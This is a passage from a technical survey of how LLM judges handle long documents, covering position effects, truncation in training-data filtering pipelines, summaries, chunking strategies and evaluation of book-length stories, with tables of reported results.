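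*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 973 real financial documents, mostly in Chinese, such as research reports, tender announcements and insurance contracts. GPT-4o inserted errors into them, and 4,123 errors remained after financial experts checked them. Some are obvious, such as a date of 30 February. Finding others requires comparing distant parts of the document, for example when the text reports growth of 10.9% and a table gives 5.7%. The judge has to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error.

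GPT-4o had the best overall F1 score, at only 48%, while two finance students averaged 64% on a sample of 100 documents. He et al. then divided each document into three parts and scored nine other models on the errors in each part.

| Judge | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
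| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 7.76 | 6.01 | 9.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.52 | 4.95 | 7.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.48 | 2.12 | 5.45 |

*Scores of He and colleagues by the position of the error.*

Seven of the nine models scored highest when the decisive passage was at the end, and six scored lowest when it was in the middle. This resembles the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle*, but with higher scores at the end. Qwen3-14B, the best model in the table, scored slightly higher at the beginning than at the end, and much lower in the middle.

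He and colleagues don't name the measure, so it is hard to tell what the numbers mean. They can't be recall over the full benchmark, because Qwen3-14B found 37.5% of all errors, which is higher than its figure for any of the three parts, and overall recall can't be higher than recall in every part. Comparisons within a row are still informative if the measure was the same for each part, but one shouldn't read 13.07 as the percentage of errors that the judge found in the middle.

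He and colleagues also didn't move the same error from place to place, so the types of errors may differ between the three parts. This could matter a lot, because Qwen3-14B found 71% of impossible dates but only 13% of calculation errors. If calculation errors are more common in the middle of a financial document, even a judge with no position effect would find a smaller share of the errors there. He and colleagues compare the pattern to the way people remember the first and last items on a list, which describes the shape of the curve but doesn't rule out a difference in the errors themselves.

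Scores varied much more between kinds of documents than between positions. The best F1 score of any model was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and under 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. These documents differ in subject as well as length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of inserted errors, suggests a different pattern. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert serious errors into machine learning papers, then removed easy cases by asking a fresh copy of the same model to find the error. The results of this filter show which sections had the errors that were hardest for the models to find.

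| Section with the error | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 60% of 40 | 53% of 17 |
| Methods | 51% of 1,273 | 56% of 541 |
| Experiments and results | 34% of 469 | 39% of 257 |

Both models missed the most errors in the experiments and results, which usually come late in a paper. But an error in an experiment may be harder to recognise than an error in a method. The samples for introductions are also small. Since neither benchmark tested the same error at different positions, their disagreement doesn't show that one model family finds errors better near the end of a paper and another near the beginning.

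### Why the curves differ

The advantage of the beginning was clearest in the artificial lists. In long question-answering inputs the end had the advantage, and in the financial documents both ends had an advantage over the middle. Some of this variation may come from the models, but the tasks also differ in ways that could change the effect of position.

One difference is where the question goes in the prompt. Liu and colleagues put it after the passages, so the last passage was next to it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser put the definition of harm before the sentences, so the first sentences were closest to it. A judge prompt can use either order, and a position effect measured with one may not hold for the other.

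The answer format may matter too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's judges had to list sentence numbers in ascending order, and Domhan and Zhu found that judges tend to write incomplete lists when a text contains many errors. A judge that stops an ascending list early leaves out sentences from the end of the text, which could make judges seem worse at reading the end than they are.

Yen and colleagues found that length also changes the curve. In real documents the content changes with position, so weak results in the middle can reflect difficult material as well as a weakness of the judge. Whoever runs the evaluation can sometimes choose the order of the material, for example when giving a judge several sources to check a summary against.

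Because of these differences, one can't use a curve from a published experiment to correct another judge's scores. It is better to test the judge directly. With the invented report, one could move the offending passage to ten different places in turn, leaving everything else the same, and then repeat this with other reports and passages. If the average score is 8 with the passage at the start and 5 with it in the middle, the position effect is 3 points. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the best and worst positions in this way to test whether a model uses its whole input reliably.

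A position effect can also create a length confound. Suppose a judge notices every offending passage in the first and last 2,000 tokens of a document, but only half of those in between. If the passage is equally likely to be anywhere, the judge will notice it 90% of the time in a 5,000-token document and 60% of the time in a 20,000-token one. The longer documents will seem cleaner even if they are just as likely to contain such a passage. In practice, the size of this error also depends on where such passages tend to occur.

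Splitting a document into chunks makes the middle shorter, but each chunk still has a middle. In the invented report, the offending passage starts exactly halfway through its chunk. A modern judge may have no trouble with 2,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had a clear dip at about that length, and the small judges in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study showed position effects at 1,500.

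## What is lost when a long document is cut to fit?

Several large pipelines for selecting training data truncate long documents. Some keep only the beginning, while others also keep the end or take text from the middle.

Some documents lose text before they reach a judge. Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training sets, cuts off files above a size limit. The limit was 1 megabyte until April 2025 and is now 5 megabytes. Web pages rarely reach it, but PDFs with images and embedded fonts often do. Hugging Face reports that about 2% of web pages and 25.6% of PDFs were incomplete in one crawl from 2023. When it built the FinePDFs dataset, it tried to download 303 million incomplete files again and got 137 million usable ones.

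### The beginning only

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to select 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text from 15 trillion tokens of web pages. In reply to a user's question (divonysus, *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*), Hugging Face confirmed that it cuts long pages to the classifier's limit of 512 tokens. In another discussion, *Limitation*, a user warns that the classifier can overlook long educational texts and says it reads only the first 1,500 characters, or about 375 tokens, though this lower figure is unconfirmed.

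It is less clear how much of each page the Llama judge read when it produced the training scores, so those scores may not match the text that the student received.

Models trained on the selected text did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the opening of a page seems informative enough for this purpose. This isn't surprising, because educational value is close to an average criterion and the opening of a textbook chapter usually resembles the rest. Most web pages are also fairly short. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a collection of web text from Essential AI, has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or about 1,000 tokens per document, so 512 tokens would cover about half of an average page. But a classifier that read whole pages might have selected even better text, and success with educational value is little evidence that the opening is enough for finding a single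 harmful paragraph.

### Both ends

For FinePDFs, Hugging Face scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If the document had more than 10,000 characters, it also scored the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher score, which gave long documents two chances to score well. The student model, ModernBERT-large, accepts inputs four times as long, so Hugging Face could have used longer excerpts.

Documents of up to about 4,000 tokens lose almost nothing under this policy, because the two excerpts meet or overlap. The exception is a small gap just below the threshold, where a document of 9,900 characters (about 2,475 tokens) loses roughly its last 400 tokens.

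The invented report has about 80,000 characters, so excerpts from both its beginning and its end would be used. Together they make up 20.5% of the text. The offending passage starts at token 9,000, nearly 7,000 tokens after the first excerpt ends and almost 9,000 before the second begins.

Keeping the higher score can also work against the criterion. One of the four scoring prompts Hugging Face tried rates how cleanly the text came out of the PDF. A document with any garbled characters should get a 0, the lowest score, even if 90% of the text is readable. This is a presence criterion in which a low score signals the problem. If the opening is clean and scores 3 while the end is garbled and scores 0, the document gets a 3. Filtering by this score was hardly better than not filtering. Keeping the higher score may have contributed to that, though Hugging Face suspects that some of its filters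 had weak results because its tests didn't cover expert knowledge.

### A piece from the middle

Essential AI had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct label 104.6 million web documents by subject, type and quality, then trained a student model with 0.5 billion parameters on the labels. Both models read documents of up to 30,000 characters in full. For longer documents, they received the first 10,000 characters, a 10,000-character slice from a random place in between, and the last 10,000 characters, with markers identifying each slice. Essential AI shortened the documents to save time, and cut by characters because even counting tokens is slow across billions of documents.

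Using the same procedure for judge and student avoids the mismatch that may affect FineWeb-Edu. It also shows much more of the invented report, 37.5%. Whether that includes the offending passage depends on where the random slice starts. It can start anywhere from character 10,000 to character 60,000, but it contains the whole passage only if it starts between characters 27,200 and 36,000, which has a probability of about 18% (8,800 out of 50,000). Rescoring the report with a new random slice could change its rating from clean to severe with no change in the text.

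The random slice is also more likely to cover some parts of the document than others. It has to fit between the two fixed slices, so a passage right after the first 10,000 characters appears in full only if the random slice starts at the very beginning of its range, which almost never happens.

Cutting seems to matter little for subject labels. The student labelled 97.6% of the pages from a hand-picked set of mathematics websites as mathematics. Three slices are plenty to tell what a document is about, and most pages are short enough that they aren't cut.

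FineMath, another Hugging Face classifier, looks for mathematical text. According to *nemo_curator.stages.math.classifiers.finemath*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's data-curation toolkit, the software first crops each document to its central 10,000 characters. The classifier then accepts at most 512 tokens. If the software keeps the start of the crop, as such tools usually do, the classifier reads tokens 8,750 to 9,262 of the invented report, which happen to include about 260 of the offending passage's 300 tokens. If the passage had started 300 tokens later, the classifier would have read none of it.

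This policy also makes the classifier read different parts of short and long documents. A 2,500-token document is too short to crop, so the classifier reads from the beginning. It starts at token 1,250 in a 5,000-token document and at token 8,750 in a 20,000-token one. Length could therefore confound the scores of mathematics texts, because introductions tend to contain fewer formulas than later pages. A long text could score higher than a short one just because the classifier skipped its introduction.

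### Reading everything

In 2026 it became easier to avoid cutting documents. In *PROPELLA-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to describe a document by 18 properties, including educational value and content safety. The models take the full document as input and can fit 64,000 tokens, more than three times the length of the invented report. The largest model takes about 10 hours to label a million documents on one H100 processor. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for more than three billion documents.

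A model can overlook a passage even when it receives the whole document. On 3,000 test documents, the largest propella-1 model reached an overall agreement of 0.779 with labels from Gemini 3 Pro (1 is perfect) and did better than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. But an overall figure mostly reflects documents of ordinary length. In the speed test, the models processed about 1,860 tokens per document, of which roughly 800 were instructions and about 1,000 were text. Kev-4B, a judge of the same size as the largest propella-1 model, was much less accurate at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000, and something similar could happen to propella-1 on a long report.

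| Pipeline | Part of the invented report that the model reads | Share | Offending passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | first 512 tokens | 2.6% | missing |
| FinePDFs | first and last 2,048 tokens | 20.5% | missing |
| Essential-Web | beginning, random middle and end, about 2,500 tokens each | 37.5% | included in full 18% of the time |
| FineMath in NVIDIA's toolkit | 512 tokens from token 8,750 | 2.6% | mostly included |
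| propella-1 | everything | 100% | included |

### The miss rate rises with length

The invented report has its passage at one particular place. To compare the policies more fairly, suppose that a passage of *p* tokens is equally likely to start anywhere in a document of *L* tokens, and that the judge reads one excerpt of *w* tokens. The passage has *L* − *p* tokens of room to move in the document and *w* − *p* in the excerpt. The probability that the judge reads all of it is therefore

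(*w* − *p*) / (*L* − *p*)

The probability that one of several non-overlapping excerpts contains the passage is the sum of their individual probabilities. If the passage is short compared with each excerpt, this sum is close to the share of the document that the judge reads. It doesn't matter whether an excerpt comes from the beginning, middle or end unless such passages are more common in some parts of documents than in others.

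The excerpts have a fixed size, so they are more likely to miss a passage as the document gets longer. The table shows this for a 300-token passage, which counts as missed if the excerpts contain only part of it.

| Document length in tokens | FineWeb-Edu and FineMath | FinePDFs | Essential-Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 82% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 96% | 93% |

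*Probability of missing a passage of 300 tokens at a random place.*

Under a presence criterion, cutting makes long documents seem cleaner. A position effect can do the same, but cutting does it even with a perfect judge. If every document contained exactly one offending passage, Essential-Web's excerpts would include that passage for all documents of 5,000 tokens but for only about a third of documents of 20,000 tokens.

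Long documents may contain more offending passages. If there is one for every 20,000 tokens, a 20,000-token document has one and a 100,000-token document has five. The excerpts would include at least one complete passage in about 34% of the shorter documents and 29% of the longer ones. The judge would therefore flag the longer documents slightly less often, even though they contain five times as much offending material.

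A criterion that averages over the whole text is much less sensitive to cuts, as long as the excerpts are typical of the rest. A random slice of the text helps because openings and endings often differ in tone from the body.

### Why truncation can look harmless

In web search, the decisive passages tend to come early in a document, so a judge that reads only the start of each document can look almost as good as one that reads everything.

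Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, tested more than 20 models that rank documents by how well they answer a search query. They compared each model with a version of itself that received only the first 512 tokens. The test collections consisted of web pages, news articles and government documents. No model gained more than 5% on average from reading further, and the one that gained 5% took 2.5 times as long. Some did worse with the longer text, including Big-Bird, which lost 7.3% on average.

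Boytsov and colleagues suspected that the explanation lay in the test collections rather than in the models' ability to use long texts. In one large collection of web pages, they located about 85% of the passages that answered the queries within the full documents. Of these, 86% started within the first 477 tokens and 71% also ended there. In a related collection where crowd workers had marked the relevant passages, the figures were 84% and 76%. The web pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, so if the passages had been spread evenly, only about a third would have started in the first 477.

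To test the explanation, they built a collection in which the relevant passage never started within the first 512 tokens. They assembled its documents from randomly chosen passages, with one relevant document for each query. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the relevant document comes first, 1/2 if second and so on, averaged over all queries. Ranking the 100 candidates at random scores 0.052.

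| Model | Trained on ordinary web pages | Trained further on late passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens only | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| BERT, chunks scored separately, highest score kept | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Longformer, longer text | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC, longer text | 0.120 | 0.397 |
| JINA, longer text | 0.069 | – |

*Mean reciprocal rank on documents whose relevant passage comes late.*

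The models with truncated input did about as badly as chance, as expected if they never received the relevant passage. More surprisingly, JINA hardly did better than chance even though it could read the late passages, and MOSAIC, which also reads longer text, was not far above chance. MOSAIC's score more than tripled after it was trained on 50,000 queries with late passages. It must have been able to use late text all along, but its original training data had led it to rely on the beginning.

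A student classifier could learn the same bias. A long window won't help much if the decisive passages in its training documents nearly always come early. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2025), the published version of the study, Boytsov and colleagues tried to remove the bias from the training data, with limited success. They found that relevant passages come early in four collections of long documents and in six others whose documents researchers usually treat as short. Rankers using commercial language models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored at chance on the late passages too.

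These documents were not very long. Even the models that read more text stopped at 1,431 tokens in the 2022 version, although Boytsov and colleagues report only marginal gains from longer inputs on the ordinary collections. The documents with late passages were also artificial strings of unrelated passages, and a model may handle a coherent page better.

A small loss on a benchmark is little evidence about the effect of truncation unless we also know where the decisive passages are. If 86% of them start on the first page, a judge that reads only that page will score well despite its failures on the rest. Web pages often answer a query early because their authors want readers to find the answer, but nobody has a similar reason to put an offending remark first. In the podcast transcript that Tice and colleagues flagged, for example, the remark came near the end.

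### Summaries instead of the text

A summary can draw on every part of a document and still be short enough for any judge. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of summaries for judging search results. GPT-4o summarised each text in about 80 or 120 tokens. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then rated the text's relevance to a query on a scale from 0 to 3, using either the full text or a summary. Human assessors had already rated the full texts.

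GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings was almost the same with the summaries as with the full texts. Mohtadi and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. On the three test collections, kappa was 0.582, 0.560 and 0.493 with the full texts, and 0.583, 0.561 and 0.493 with the 80-token summaries.

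The scores did shift. GPT-4o rated 21.1% of the texts in the newest collection irrelevant when it read them in full and 26.1% when it read the 80-token summaries. In this case the shift was an improvement, because it brought GPT-4o closer to the human assessors, who rated 37.3% irrelevant. But if a pipeline summarised only its longest documents, they would get lower scores than equally relevant short ones.

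Llama was less stable. In one collection, it rated 54% of the full texts irrelevant, compared with 30% of the 80-token summaries and 63% of the 120-token summaries.

The main problem with applying these results to long documents is that the texts were short. In the newest collection they averaged about 363 tokens, so a 120-token summary kept a third of the length. A summary that long would keep less than 1% of the invented report, and the offending passage's proportional share would be two tokens. GPT-4o was also instructed to focus on the main ideas, and its prompt didn't include the query that the judge would later use. A summariser following this instruction should leave out a harmful aside in an otherwise harmless report, because the aside isn't a main idea.

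A summariser instructed to look for harmful passages has to judge the full document itself, so it faces the same problems with length and position as a judge would. Summarising also means paying for a model to read every document in full once. For the newest collection, Mohtadi and colleagues put the cost of judging at $35 with full texts and $23 with summaries, but those figures leave out the cost of writing the summaries. Summaries save money overall when many queries or criteria reuse them. This may be worthwhile for average criteria, especially with a strong judge, but relying on a general summary would be risky for presence criteria.

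### When the prompt itself gets cut

Cutting a document can also do harm beyond removing part of the evidence. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had preferred. Six of the judges could take only 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so some prompts had to be cut. Mittal and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on prompts that fitted and prompts that didn't.

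| Judge | Code completion | Chat | Code edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 42 → 19 | 30 → 16 | 36 → 26 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 47 → 18 | 33 → 22 | 37 → 35 |
| Prometheus 2 | 34 → 21 | 37 → 24 | 28 → 24 |
| Skywork Critic | 49 → 32 | 52 → 51 | 34 → 25 |
| PairRM | 54 → 49 | 53 → 51 | 50 → 46 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 55 → 100 | 46 → 54 | 47 → 43 |

*Accuracy in percent on prompts that fitted and on prompts that lost text.*

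Accuracy was lower on the cut prompts in 16 of 18 comparisons, a gap Mittal and colleagues call consistent. GRM-Gemma-2B did better on cut prompts in the other two. Its 100% accuracy on code completion is probably based on only a handful of examples. Many of the other figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because the judges had to choose the same answer in both orders and often didn't.

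The largest drops are bigger than one would expect from losing a little context. In the chat setting, the prompt contains the user's request followed by the two answers. If the software cuts from the end, the judge loses some or all of the second answer and can't compare the two fairly. Shortening the document before inserting it into the prompt is therefore safer, because the criterion and anything else the judge needs stay complete.

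The comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to cutting, because the prompts that lost text were also longer, and choosing between two long pieces of code may be harder even for a judge that reads both in full. One could separate the two effects by shortening prompts that already fit and running the same judge on them again. The code and the developer's preference would stay the same, so only the missing text could explain a change in accuracy.

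## What can a judge not see when it reads one chunk at a time?

Chunking covers the whole document, but a judge that receives only the fifth chunk of a report lacks the context of the first four. It can therefore mistake a harmless passage for a harmful one, or the reverse, however well it reads the chunk itself.

### Meaning that depends on other chunks

Suppose a history of propaganda reprints a hateful pamphlet and then refutes it. If the refutation starts in the next chunk, the judge receives only the pamphlet and will probably give that chunk a top score for hate speech. That score is correct if the aim is to remove every hateful sentence, quoted or not, but wrong if the criterion is "promotes hatred".

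Language models sometimes mistake words a writer is rejecting for the writer's own view, even when the text they receive includes the refutation. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on expert-written replies to hateful statements. The replies often repeat some of the original words to reject them. GPT-4 took the repeated words for the writer's own view in 20% of the replies, and in a separate test it labelled 8.9% of the replies hateful. Current judges are probably better at this, but a judge that reads one chunk at a time still can't take account of a refutation in another chunk.

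Pronouns can lead a judge to flag harmless text or miss harmful text when an earlier chunk says what they refer to. "They must be driven out before winter" sounds like a threat against people if the judge can't see the earlier chunk explaining that "they" are rats in a grain store. The judge may also mistake "Heat it gently, then add the second liquid" for a cooking recipe when an earlier chunk said the product is a nerve agent.

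A judge that reads one chunk at a time can miss contradictions between chunks. For example, a novel's heroine might lose her left hand in chapter 2 and play the piano with both hands in chapter 19.

Giving the judge the whole novel doesn't fully solve this. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a judge list the contradictions in AI-written stories. The number it listed per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by roughly 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. So the judge listed only about 1.8 times as many contradictions in a 100,000-word story as in a 20,000-word one. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. Domhan and Zhu similarly found that judges write incomplete lists of translation errors.

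To fix this, they inserted a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge still receives the whole story, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. This keeps the list of contradictions short and still lets the judge compare chapter 19 with chapter 2, but each request contains a very long text.

Omissions are also difficult to judge, because content missing from one chunk may appear in another. Suppose a cleaning manual should warn against mixing bleach with ammonia, and the warning appears once, in the seventh of ten chunks. If the judge has to decide whether each chunk lacks the warning, it will correctly answer yes nine times, even though the manual includes it.

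Judges are bad at noticing omissions even when they have all the text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it, either intact or with one error. They measured how reliably the judge gave the flawed version the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

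Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Still, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of the intact notes. The same approach could work with chunks. "Does this chunk contain the warning?" is a presence criterion, and the manual omits the warning only if the answer is no for all ten chunks. Writing such a criterion requires knowing in advance what the document should contain.

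Finally, a chunk boundary can split the decisive passage. One chunk might end with a list of ingredients and the next begin with the instructions for combining them, so each half looks milder than the whole. If the passage has *p* tokens, is equally likely to start anywhere, and is shorter than a chunk of *c* tokens, the probability of a split is about *p*/*c*. For a 300-token passage, that is 58% with chunks of 512 tokens, 15% with chunks of 2,000 and 4% with chunks of 8,000. The invented report avoids this problem only because its offending passage happens to be in the middle of the fifth chunk.

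### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, describe the quality of a chunked system as a product of three factors, each at most 1:

quality = task × merging × model

The task factor is the share of the ideal score that remains if every chunk gets a perfect answer and the answers are merged as well as possible. The merging factor covers the loss from the merging method actually used, and the model factor covers the model's mistakes on individual chunks. Multiplying the factors gives the share of the ideal score that the system reaches, which is 73% if each factor is 0.9.

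Shorter chunks tend to improve the model factor, because models make fewer mistakes on short inputs. But a better model can't improve the task factor. When the answer depends on how two chunks relate, that information is lost if the chunk results don't preserve it.

Xu and colleagues split inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and tested models of the GPT-4o generation on them. Splitting made little difference for looking up a value in a list. It helped with summaries, questions about a text, and tasks such as finding the second smallest number in a long list. Weaker models that received chunks often beat GPT-4o when it received the whole input. Splitting failed when the model had to work out the name of a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread across the dialogue.

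A newer comparison, *ChunkRank* (2026), found less benefit from chunking. A model answered questions from either a whole document or separate chunks, and the system kept the first answer that any chunk produced. The two methods were about equal on two sets of questions, where chunks scored 36 and whole documents 35 on the first, and 59 and 57 on the second. On questions that required evidence from several places, chunks scored 34.6 and whole documents 55.1. Those documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and *ChunkRank* deliberately split them into pieces of at most 256. The result therefore shows that splitting can destroy a connection, but not how often this happens with larger chunks. Keeping the first answer is also a crude way to merge results.

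Some of the loss is avoidable if the question asked about each chunk differs from the question asked about the whole document. For example, when looking for the second smallest number in a list, asking for the second smallest number in each chunk can miss the answer, because the answer might be the smallest number in its chunk. Xu and colleagues' system asks for the two smallest numbers in each chunk, which always include the right answer.

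The same idea can catch some contradictions. In *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis*, Pham (2026) had GPT-5 extract details such as a character's role or actions from each chunk into a shared record. If a later chunk gives a different value for the same detail, the record keeps both. A record with a field for a report's budget would contain both the $2 million from page 3 and the $5 million from page 40, and a second request could flag the conflict. But the method can't catch contradictions about details the record has no field for.

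### Chunk size, boundaries and overlap

Small chunks split more passages and leave the judge with less context. They also need more requests, each with its own copy of the criterion. Large chunks bring back the problems with length and position that chunking was meant to avoid.

The best chunk size depends on the model and the task, so it makes sense to try several sizes on a few documents. For questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, Xu and colleagues found that chunks of 32,000 tokens were best for GPT-4o-mini and 16,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. For summaries, Llama did best with 8,000. Testing each size on five random documents often identified the best size or one that scored almost as well. Testing on three was less reliable. For Llama's question answering, it led to choosing chunks of 2,000 tokens, which scored 0.55 instead of 0.63.

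The simplest way to split a document is to cut after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence. Cutting at the end of a sentence, paragraph or chapter keeps more related text together but makes chunks unequal in length. Page breaks are poor places to cut because text regularly continues on the next page, as *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes in its work on generating exam questions from teaching material.

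*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) compared these choices with chunks of 50 to 500 tokens from Wikipedia. Chunks that kept sentences whole led to better answers than chunks cut at fixed lengths. Grouping sentences by similar meaning was no better than just keeping sentences whole, except perhaps when the model received more than about 5,000 tokens of chunks.

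Overlap repeats the end of one chunk at the start of the next. If the overlap is at least as long as the decisive passage, at least one chunk will contain the whole passage. Pham used chunks of about 30,000 characters with an overlap of 2,000, which keeps passages of up to about 500 tokens whole. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a study of long legal documents, added a chunk across every boundary, made of the latter part of one chunk and the first part of the next. This would turn the invented report's ten chunks into nineteen.

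If each chunk shares a fraction *r* of its text with the next, the number of chunks grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *r*), so a 20% overlap produces about 1.25 times as many chunks. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable benefit from overlap and recommend against it. In Xu and colleagues' test, an overlap of 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly marginal effects.

These results may not apply to judging. In Bennani and Moslonka's system, a search step selected a few chunks for each question, and a fact split between two chunks often appears elsewhere in Wikipedia. A judged document may contain an offending passage only once, so overlap is more useful for a presence criterion. For an average criterion, a split passage matters little, and overlap can distort the result slightly because the repeated text counts twice.

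### Context supplied with the chunk

Another option is to give the judge information about the rest of the document. Adding the title and the headings above the chunk takes the least compute. *DocETL* (2024), a system for processing long documents, can add the full path of headings to each chunk, and its example is a 74-page legal contract. A path such as "Propaganda of the 1920s, Reprinted sources, Pamphlet 3" would show a judge that the hateful text is a quotation.

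*DocETL* can also add text from neighbouring chunks, which would often show what a pronoun refers to or include the start of a refutation. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that generates test questions from documents, supplies a summary of the whole document with each chunk. A summary can show what a document is about, but it may well leave out the detail the judge needs.

Generated context can also be wrong. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of searching legal texts, gave a language model the document and had it write a short introduction to each chunk. Some introductions only paraphrased the chunk, and others missed its topic. The paper's suspected explanation is that the model couldn't find the chunk in the long document, which would mean the problem with long inputs had moved to an earlier step. An error in a summary of the whole document could be worse, since it would affect every chunk.

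The judge may also score the context instead of the chunk. If each request includes the chunk's two neighbours, the offending passage in the invented report appears in the requests for chunks 4, 5 and 6, and all three could get an 8. The prompt should therefore mark which text to score and which is only context, as Wan and Chen did with their marker.

Suppose the criterion and instructions take 500 tokens. Judging the invented report in ten separate chunks of 2,000 tokens then takes ten calls and 25,000 input tokens, compared with one call and 20,500 input tokens for the whole report.

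The second design uses an overlap of 400 tokens and adds a 300-token summary of the report to each chunk. It needs 13 chunks, which contain 24,800 tokens of text. With the instructions and summaries, the judge processes 35,200 tokens. Writing the summary takes one more call that reads the full 20,000-token report, for a total of 14 calls and about 55,000 tokens. This is more than twice as many tokens as the first design uses, but far fewer than the 16 million needed to judge one sentence at a time with the full report in context.

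### Chunks in one conversation

A judge can also receive the chunks one after another in the same conversation, so it can still see all the earlier text. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Co-LMLM* to prepare training data for a small language model that looks facts up instead of memorising them. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the facts in each document and write a question and answer for each one.

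While trying out prompts, they noticed that the annotations got much worse as documents got longer. They then sent each document 512 tokens at a time in a single conversation, waiting for the annotated version of each chunk before sending the next. They write that this "dramatically increased annotation quality", though it used more tokens.

The practitioners make this remark in an appendix and report no controlled test of the two methods. Their task also differs from scoring. Gemini had to reproduce the whole text with the facts marked, so a long document required an even longer answer, and long answers seem to be difficult in themselves. A judge that returns one number per chunk might benefit less from chunking.

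Sending the chunks in one conversation would fix the problem in the rats example, because the judge would already have received the explanation. It wouldn't fix the pamphlet example, because the judge scores the pamphlet before it receives the refutation. By the last chunk, the conversation also contains the whole document, so the effects of long inputs could return.

Each request includes everything sent before, so the total number of tokens grows quickly. With chunks of 512 tokens, the invented report would need 40 requests, and the model would process about 420,000 tokens of report text, not counting instructions and replies. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, it would process 110,000.

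### Judging whole novels

The most direct comparison of ways to judge very long texts is *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025), which uses novels. Yang and Jin collected 600 books published between 2024 and January 2025, chosen because they were too recent to be in the judges' training data, and used 150 of them as a test set. The books average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. They took readers' average ratings and 340,000 reviews from Goodreads.

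They compared three methods:

- **Chapter average.** The judge scores each chapter separately, and the book's score is the mean. With each chapter, the judge receives the book's title, genres and premise and a summary of the earlier plot.
- **Running score.** After each chapter, the judge updates its review and score of the book so far. It receives the new chapter, a summary of the earlier ones and its previous evaluation.
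- **Summary.** A model goes through the book chapter by chapter and builds up a summary of the plot and characters. The judge then scores this summary together with some excerpts that show the writing style.

Six models served as judges. For each method, Yang and Jin used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the judge's ranking of the books matched the ranking by readers' ratings. On the scale in the table, 100 means the two rankings put every pair of books in the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −100 means the reverse order. Ignoring ties, a value of 15 means the judge and the readers agree on about 57.5% of pairs.

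| Judge | Chapter average | Running score | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 13.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 9.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

*Kendall's correlation between judges' overall scores and readers' ratings, multiplied by 100.*

Yang and Jin also gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v2.5 whole books that fit within 128,000 tokens, each in a single request. The correlations were only 5.5 and 4.8. The judges often wrote generic criticism that missed what was specific to the book.

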